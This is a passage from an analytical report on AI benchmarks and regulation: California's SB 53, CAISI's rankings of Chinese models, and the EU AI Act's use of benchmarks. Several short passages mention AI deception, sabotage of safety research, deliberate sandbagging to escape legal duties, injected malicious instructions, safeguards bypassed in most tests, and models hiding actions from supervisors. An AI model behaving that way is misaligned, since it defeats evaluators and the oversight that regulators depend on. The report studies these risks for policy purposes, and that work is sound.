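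An early dispute under the law concerned the wording of one such framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

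An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. If a developer can decide what its own rules mean in the card for the model they apply to, those rules do little to restrain it. Without SB 53, though, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. Violating the law can lead to fines of up to millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that the law set a low floor because it basically required companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

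New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It will take effect on 1 January 2027, as will the first part of the Illinois law. The Illinois law covers frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and classes them as large if they also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, WTOP News reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Developers are unlikely to write separate cards for the other 47 states, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine's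 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard".

From 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year and publish a summary of their findings. This addresses a weakness of both indexes, whose graders mostly have to take companies at their word. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. That will be a problem wherever a framework describes its danger thresholds in words rather than numbers, and reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that most frameworks do. An auditor will be able to check whether a company followed its framework, but a company with vague thresholds could pass the audit without doing much to reduce the risk.

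## US government rankings of Chinese models

State laws leave AI developers to report on themselves, but the US government tests some models itself and publishes the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated a series of Chinese models since September 2025. In 2026 it began to estimate how many months they trail the leading American models. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

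### Nine tests in five domains

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of each test that each model solved.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| | PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
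| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (not public) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined capability score | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The cyber test has 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must find and exploit a security flaw. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of them and estimated its score on the whole set. FrontierScience, which OpenAI wrote, has science olympiad problems and harder research questions. The three mathematics tests use problems taken from high-school competitions or modelled on them.

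CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The other non-public test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures abstract reasoning. It is "semi-private", which means that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

### From solved tasks to a capability score

To combine the tests, CAISI uses item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

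P(i solves j) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The formula is equivalent to the one Arena uses for two competing models, with a task in place of the second model.

A model's odds of success on a task are its probability of solving the task divided by its probability of failing, here equal to e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI converts capability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek, so its odds on any task are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). In later reports, CAISI defines the scale so that every 400 points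 multiply the odds by ten, as on Arena's scale, which would make the ratio about 14.

Twelve times the odds is often a smaller difference than it sounds. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance, but if DeepSeek has a 95% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99.6% chance. The gap in overall test scores is also narrower than it sounds, because tests mix easy and hard tasks. If DeepSeek had a 95% chance on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest, it would average 50%, and GPT-5.5 would average only about 70%.

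CAISI's version of the method has one parameter for each task, its difficulty, whereas Epoch AI's also estimates a slope for each test. CAISI chose the simpler version because it was easy to use and predicted results well. Both versions give each model a single score, which cannot show that a model is strong in one domain and weak in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, tied with GPT-5.5 on PUMaC but was 39 percentage points behind it on the cyber test.

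CAISI gives equal weight to each domain and to each test within a domain, so among these nine tests, the single cyber test counts three times as much as any of the mathematics tests. The three tests on which DeepSeek trails most, the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, carry half of the total weight. Simply averaging the percentages with these weights gives GPT-5.5 83 and DeepSeek 63, and the cyber and abstract reasoning tests account for 72% of the difference.

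### Eight months or two

CAISI converts the score into a time lag by plotting models by capability and release date and finding the American model that performed similarly. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Trend lines through the best models from each country showed a similar lag.

If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier had risen 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. The 95% interval around DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way, about half a month of progress at that rate. Sampling error therefore can't account for the difference between eight months and two.

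The choice of tests can change how far behind a model appears. DeepSeek's technical report showed its model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found much the same on some of its own tests. The DeepSeek model beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. A developer that published only those results would make its model look two months behind, even though the scores were accurate.

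CAISI's figure is the better summary of the two because CAISI chose its tests without regard to the results. Still, it averages near-parity in mathematics with large deficits elsewhere, so the "eight months" lag does not apply equally to a buyer who needs help with mathematics and one who needs a security tool. CAISI also measures the lag from release dates, so Chinese models seem closer when an American company holds back a finished model for safety testing.

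### Private tests and the fairness of the set-up

Because PortBench is a held-out test, outsiders can't run it or check its tasks for errors, and CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of the test when it published the evaluation. But DeepSeek had little chance to train its model on the private tasks, and the model did far worse on the two non-public tests than on most of the public ones.

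The private tests explain only part of the gap. If they are left out and the other four domains count equally, GPT-5.5's lead in the plain average shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 13. Most of the remaining lead comes from the cyber test, which is public. DeepSeek may therefore be weak at long, unfamiliar tasks that require a model to work as an agent, as well as at tests it could not prepare for.

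Keeping the questions secret also protects the test less well against American developers than against Chinese ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it controlled, but according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the questions have to leave its own systems. There is no sign that either company has used the questions, but if a private task did leak this way, American models would be more likely to benefit.

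CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, to show that it had not weakened the model by running it badly. The matching score is good evidence that CAISI ran the model properly on question-and-answer tests. It is weaker evidence for the agent tasks where DeepSeek did worst, because those use a scaffold and GPQA doesn't. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and the same limits on how much text it could process, which may not bring out the best in every model.

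CAISI also kept SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had rejected it in February over faulty tests and memorised answers. This probably helped DeepSeek, because GPT-5.5 was already close to the highest score that OpenAI thought a model could reach without passing a flawed task. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on Verified and by 34 on PortBench.

### The cost comparison

To compare costs, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public tests or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text that companies charge for. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven tests compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

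That rule suits a buyer looking for the cheapest model at about DeepSeek's level. It also excludes every American model whose price would make DeepSeek look cheap, so the result doesn't show how much Chinese models save compared with the American models companies use. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but only about a fifth as much for input it had recently processed, so its prices compare better on long tasks that return to the same text.

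An earlier comparison had the opposite result. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, incorrectly reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. The correct figure is about 54%, because a dollar is 54% more than 65 cents.

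### A referee with a national interest

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which wants American companies to win. When CAISI published its first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST put the statement near the top of its announcement. CAISI was more careful in the report itself. As MeriTalk pointed out, it wrote that including a model was not a claim that the model was superior, and that the measurements had known methodological limitations.

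The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the US and China widening, while Artificial Analysis' index showed it holding fairly steady. This makes it less certain that the gap is widening than that it exists, but it does not prove CAISI's chart wrong, since the two organisations use different tests and scales.

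CAISI has sometimes described Chinese models ungenerously. In December 2025, it called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, one of the two cyber tests, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%. It also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

However, CAISI has also published results that suit Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American comparator on most tests. In July 2026 it reported that publicly known attacks that plant malicious instructions in an agent's work never succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whereas in 2025 it had reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to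 10% lower without it. An evaluator determined to make Chinese models look bad would probably not have done this. Bias seems more likely in CAISI's choice of comparisons and in how officials describe them than in the scores.

### The series from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI changed its tests often, and by mid-2026 it was paying particular attention to cyber abilities.

| Published | Model | Main finding on capability |
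|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a US model about 6 months older; about 4 months in cyber |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (cyber only) | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading models |
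| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (cyber only) | Most capable open-weight model in cyber; about 4 months behind |

A change of tests may explain much of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six. Between the two evaluations, CAISI removed ARC-AGI-2, and with it the whole domain of abstract reasoning. It also added ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which it had no result for DeepSeek. The two models scored similarly on the eight tests that both took, with GLM-5.2 7 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the capture-the-flag puzzles and within about 2 points on all the others.

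*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI produced with Britain's AI Security Institute, had an even narrower base. It estimated the model's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious stage of an attack, running code of its choice on the target. The leading models reached that stage on 20 tasks on average. In a separate simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

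That same month, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Both results can be right, because Arena's voters chose the code they preferred, while the two governments tested whether the model could break into software.

Other organisations also measure the delay, and their estimates differ, so a "months behind" figure means little without the name of the organisation and its tests. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks. Its estimates for leading open-weight models ranged from four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers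 say*. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for the same model, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Scoring Communist Party narratives

The first two evaluations also tested how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. CAISI asked questions on politically sensitive subjects and calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. NIST said that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were low. TechRepublic gives 5% for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

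Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded both the questions and the list of talking points since testing DeepSeek V3.1, so the scores don't show that Kimi repeated twice as much propaganda. On the new set, Kimi's score in Chinese was about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528's.

The differences between languages are useful to know because a company that tested a model only in English could miss what its Chinese-speaking customers would see. But CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, and repeating a claim differs from refusing to discuss a subject. A model that refused to answer every sensitive question could score close to zero. The test also covers only one government's narratives, so a low score does not show that a model is politically neutral. CAISI did not report the score for DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

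### Use in policy

CAISI conducts the evaluations because President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. The plan also calls for CAISI to assess the state of international competition and the adoption of foreign AI, so ranking countries is part of its assignment.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In their joint report, they concluded that policymakers could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag supports this conclusion, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months does not.

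The committee also relied on tests by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. This may matter more to security officials than exactly how far behind the model is, because a model four months behind can still do serious damage if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

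The size of the lead also matters in the debate over slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On that view, cutting the lead from eight months to four would halve the time available for caution. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, doubts that decisions depend on such numbers. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Fear that China is catching up had persisted through a year of evaluations that showed it behind. This is one observer's account, but it fits the way officials have used CAISI's work, citing a large gap as proof of American strength and a small one as a reason for urgency.

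Chinese state media prefer to express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap can hide a large difference in reliability. On SMT 2025, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96%, so DeepSeek made four times as many mistakes.

### Federal and private purchasing

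CAISI can influence federal purchasing more directly through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. In March 2026 the two signed a memorandum of understanding covering USAi, a platform where government employees can try AI models. GSA says this helps agencies find useful tools before deciding what to buy.

Under its agreement with GSA, CAISI will help write guidelines for assessing models before agencies use them and develop tools for measuring performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). MeriTalk reports that CAISI will also select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. GSA says the aim is to make tests clearer and more consistent across government.

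The announced terms do not bar a model for being a certain number of months behind. But if agencies adopt CAISI's methods, its choice of tests could affect which products they buy, even without a legal requirement. The agreement also calls for tests in agencies' real workflows, which should be more useful to a buyer than a national ranking. For example, a tax office needs to know how well a model handles tax letters, and none of the nine tests in the DeepSeek evaluation would show that.

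Private buyers seem to give the rankings little weight. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the House investigators they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, open-weight models received 60% of American traffic in August 2026, and most of them were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, so for many companies a model eight months behind is good enough.

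## Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. Unlike the US government's rankings, it can attach legal duties to a model's test results. It refers to benchmarks in several places but doesn't name any, so companies, standards bodies and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have to supply them.

### Article 15: accuracy without a number

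The Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as safety components of medical devices and some systems that identify people by their faces. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but the Act does not say what level is appropriate. Instead, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, the Commission must work with bodies such as metrology authorities, which oversee weights and measures, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Commission can meet this obligation even if no usable benchmark results.

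Companies must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 74*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, urges them to avoid misleading statements. But if one company accurately declared 98% accuracy on passport photos and another 94% on security-camera footage, a buyer still wouldn't know which system would make fewer mistakes at the buyer's own entrance.

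Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, were supposed to settle such questions. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to one, a product that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards for high-risk systems are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the Act, cites this delay, along with late guidance and unprepared national authorities, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

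| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, including Article 15 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, including Article 15 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. When it does, cybersecurity will be easier to demonstrate than accuracy, because a system that meets the requirements of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap.

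The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are in force. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, get access to them and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Article 51: benchmarks beside computing power

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The evidence can include "indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also place a model in this category, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria listed in Annex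 XIII. These include the size or quality of the training data and the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law. Developers can count operations without arguing over which test to use. But the count doesn't reflect the quality of the training data, which can greatly affect what a model can do. The chairs who drafted the safety part of the EU's code of practice warned in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the threshold might soon stop working well. They had written their rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

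Benchmarks could correct for this, and Article 51 lets the Commission add them through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers lawmakers have given it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, includes the computing threshold but no named benchmark or passing score.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, any benchmarks the Commission might choose should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Researchers can check whether a benchmark predicts results on other tests, but checking whether it predicts large-scale disasters is much harder because so few have occurred.

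### A proposed formula

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how benchmarks might work in practice. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests using six public tests together: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, MATH (a mathematics test, hardest level only), HumanEval and part of SWE-bench Verified (both coding tests), and part of MLE-Bench (a test of machine-learning work). The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

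They worked out an example with four of the tests and more than 30 models. They used principal component analysis, the same technique as the Safetywashing study, to find the weights, with each test score expressed as a number from 0 to 1:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The illustrative threshold is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that scored 72%, 50%, 55% and 88% on the four tests would get a combined score of 1.26 and count as having high-impact capabilities. If the model got another 18 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions wrong, its combined score would fall to 0.97, just below the threshold.

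Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a low score could spare them extra duties under the EU AI Act. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to deter companies from failing on purpose, since customers see the same tests. That argument is weaker if a company can advertise a high score from one test set-up and give the regulator a low score from another. They therefore also recommend fixed instructions for running each test, and say that if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the same method, its result should prevail.

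Hobbhahn and colleagues' conditions for choosing tests conflict. A test should be public, so that companies can assess themselves, but public questions can leak into training data. It should also be widely accepted, which might mean over 100 citations or regular use in companies' own comparisons, but tests become saturated while still popular. OpenAI has since rejected SWE-bench Verified, one of the six tests, and Artificial Analysis has dropped another, GPQA Diamond, from its index as saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated this and recommended revising the tests and threshold every six months, which would be very fast for a legal rule.

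### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Few such methods existed when the duty took effect. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, explains how a company might comply.

A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards needed at each. While developing a model, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. Automated benchmarks suit this stage, when evaluations don't have to meet the Code's full technical requirements. Before release, the company must do a complete assessment, which always covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation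 and loss of human control over AI.

The full evaluations have to bring out the most a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must match the skills of people who might misuse the model and guard against the model deceiving them. Testers might give the model better tools, more computing time or extra training. According to the institute's comparison of companies, Anthropic reported pass@5 results for some weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pass@5 gives credit if at least one of five attempts succeeds, which makes sense here because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

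Qualified outside evaluators also have to test the model, with access to its internal workings and to versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company can skip this if it cannot find a suitable evaluator despite reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark results. Results on an ordinary benchmark could therefore affect whether anyone outside the company tests a model for dangerous abilities.

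The company chooses most of the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template for companies to adapt, with a section on "selecting or building suitable evaluations" (METR, 2025). The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can dispute the company's choice but does not issue a list of tests.

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and report on how they assessed each model and reduced its risks. They review the framework at least once a year and record how and why they changed it. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what they send, so the regulator may see much more than the public does. The US state laws, by contrast, focus on what companies publish.

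### The Commission researchers' review

Some of the Commission's researchers, writing in a personal capacity, have warned against relying heavily on benchmarks (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025). Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, notes that a scientific panel and a board of national representatives are also expected under the Act to contribute to new benchmarks.

They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. They started with one well-known critique, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and did the same for each relevant paper they found. More than half of the papers dated from 2023 or later. They grouped the problems into nine overlapping categories.

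One problem with benchmarks is poor documentation, which makes it hard to find out who built a dataset and how. Another is weak construct validity, since many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. This is especially serious for fairness and bias, where people disagree about the right answer and a precise score can give false certainty. The review also criticises tests that run once, on text alone, although people use models repeatedly and with images, sound and other software. Commercial competition adds to these problems because companies value a record score more than a careful account of a model's faults. A model can also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", which matters more once a low score has legal advantages.

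The review is a good guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. Eriksson and colleagues deliberately looked for criticism and left out most papers that introduce or simply use benchmarks, so a benchmark that worked well had little chance of being included.

The remedies proposed in the review include clear documentation, defined tasks, tests that change over time, and checks for errors and unintended effects as well as performance. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of the review, says policymakers should help assess which benchmarks people can trust. The Act doesn't yet include a procedure for approving or rejecting a benchmark on these grounds.

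### What 194,955 questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular tests match the dangers the Code describes. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam, TruthfulQA, the bias test BBQ, and two reasoning tests, BIG-Bench Hard and CommonsenseQA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each question by which of 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies from the Code it seemed to test, if any. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

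| Capability or tendency in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
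| Automated AI research | 0 |

The zeros are the most important result because these three capabilities are central to the risk of losing control of an AI. They are also believable, since one would not expect a school-style exam to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

The study's large numbers are less reliable. It counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, more than seven times as many as the benchmark's creators reported, probably because the study included practice questions distributed with the test. It also counts any factual question as a test of hallucination, so a model that doesn't know some chemistry appears to have a behavioural problem. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for an academic exam. The human experts checked only 30 questions from that exam.

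The study's estimate that 88% of the questions cover harmful manipulation has the same weakness. Most of those questions concern hallucination or bias, and only 0.3% of all the questions directly test manipulation or deception.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. Prandi and colleagues picked tests that companies commonly cite, plus Humanity's Last Exam, and left out coding tests and specialised tests of dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that companies also commission private evaluations. Caban later wrongly described the result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", when the study covered six benchmarks. The study gives good evidence that a company could not satisfy the Code with the general exams in its launch announcements, but it doesn't show that no public test of the missing capabilities exists.

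### What a company could show with public tests

The Act presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. A company about to release such a model could assess it with existing public tests and measures. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, lists candidates for each of the four risks.

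| Risk | Available test or measure | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CyberSecEval, from Meta | Whether the model can carry out prepared hacking tasks | How much it would help a skilled attacker against a real target |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AILuminate | How often it answers plainly harmful requests | What it could explain with its safeguards removed |
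| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay, from OpenAI | Whether it can persuade another AI to send money | Whether it could change many people's behaviour over long conversations |
| Loss of control | METR's time horizon | How long a task it can finish alone half the time, measured by how long a person would need | Whether it would hide its actions from its supervisors |

Public tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If the model solved 150 of 300 hacking tasks, the company would know it had a serious cyber capability. If it solved none, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 such tasks would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A better scaffold might raise that chance further.

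The company would therefore have to add its own evaluations. Vanschoren quotes a draft of the Code that lists simulations, attacks by human experts, and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. These cost more than benchmarks, so Vanschoren suggests reserving the most expensive tests for models that pass an initial capability threshold or that people will use in sensitive settings. The company could run the public benchmarks in days and use the results to decide what to test further.

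### Whether the law turns a private test into a standard

Article 51 refers to "benchmarks" only in general terms, which does not make MMLU or any other test a legal standard. A company can submit its scores as evidence, but the Commission can find them unconvincing. Companies can also rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that it does not create a presumption of compliance, as a harmonised standard would.

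A private test could still acquire legal force. The clearest way would be for the Commission to name it in a delegated act with a passing score, but a harmonised standard could also require it. Either way, the test's owner would have written part of a rule that other companies must follow. That is a real possibility with the six tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested. OpenAI created two of them, HumanEval and MLE-Bench, and helped create a third, SWE-bench Verified. If all six were adopted, OpenAI would have helped create half the tests used to decide which models, including its own, face stricter rules.

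A test could also become hard to avoid without any official decision. The Code often expects companies to use methods that are at least "state of the art", and in practice the largest developers and their evaluators strongly influence what counts. If they all adopted the same cyber test, a smaller company that left it out would probably have to explain why to the AI Office. The company could argue that another method was just as good, since the Code allows alternatives, but running the popular test would usually be easier.

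## How rankings change conduct without legal force

When a company runs a popular test to avoid having to explain why it didn't, it is responding to pressure that no law created. Governments and universities felt this kind of pressure long before AI developers did. Researchers have studied rankings of countries and American law schools for about two decades, and they have better evidence of what those rankings changed than anyone has yet collected on AI.

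### Indicators as a form of government

Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012), in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, stress that an indicator has a name as well as numbers or ranks. A census table of how many people are under 15, of working age or over 64 is just data. Dividing the combined youngest and oldest groups by the middle one and calling the result a "dependency ratio" makes it an indicator, because the name implies that dependency exists and that the ratio measures it. An indicator's name can also stay the same while its contents change, as happened with the Intelligence Index.

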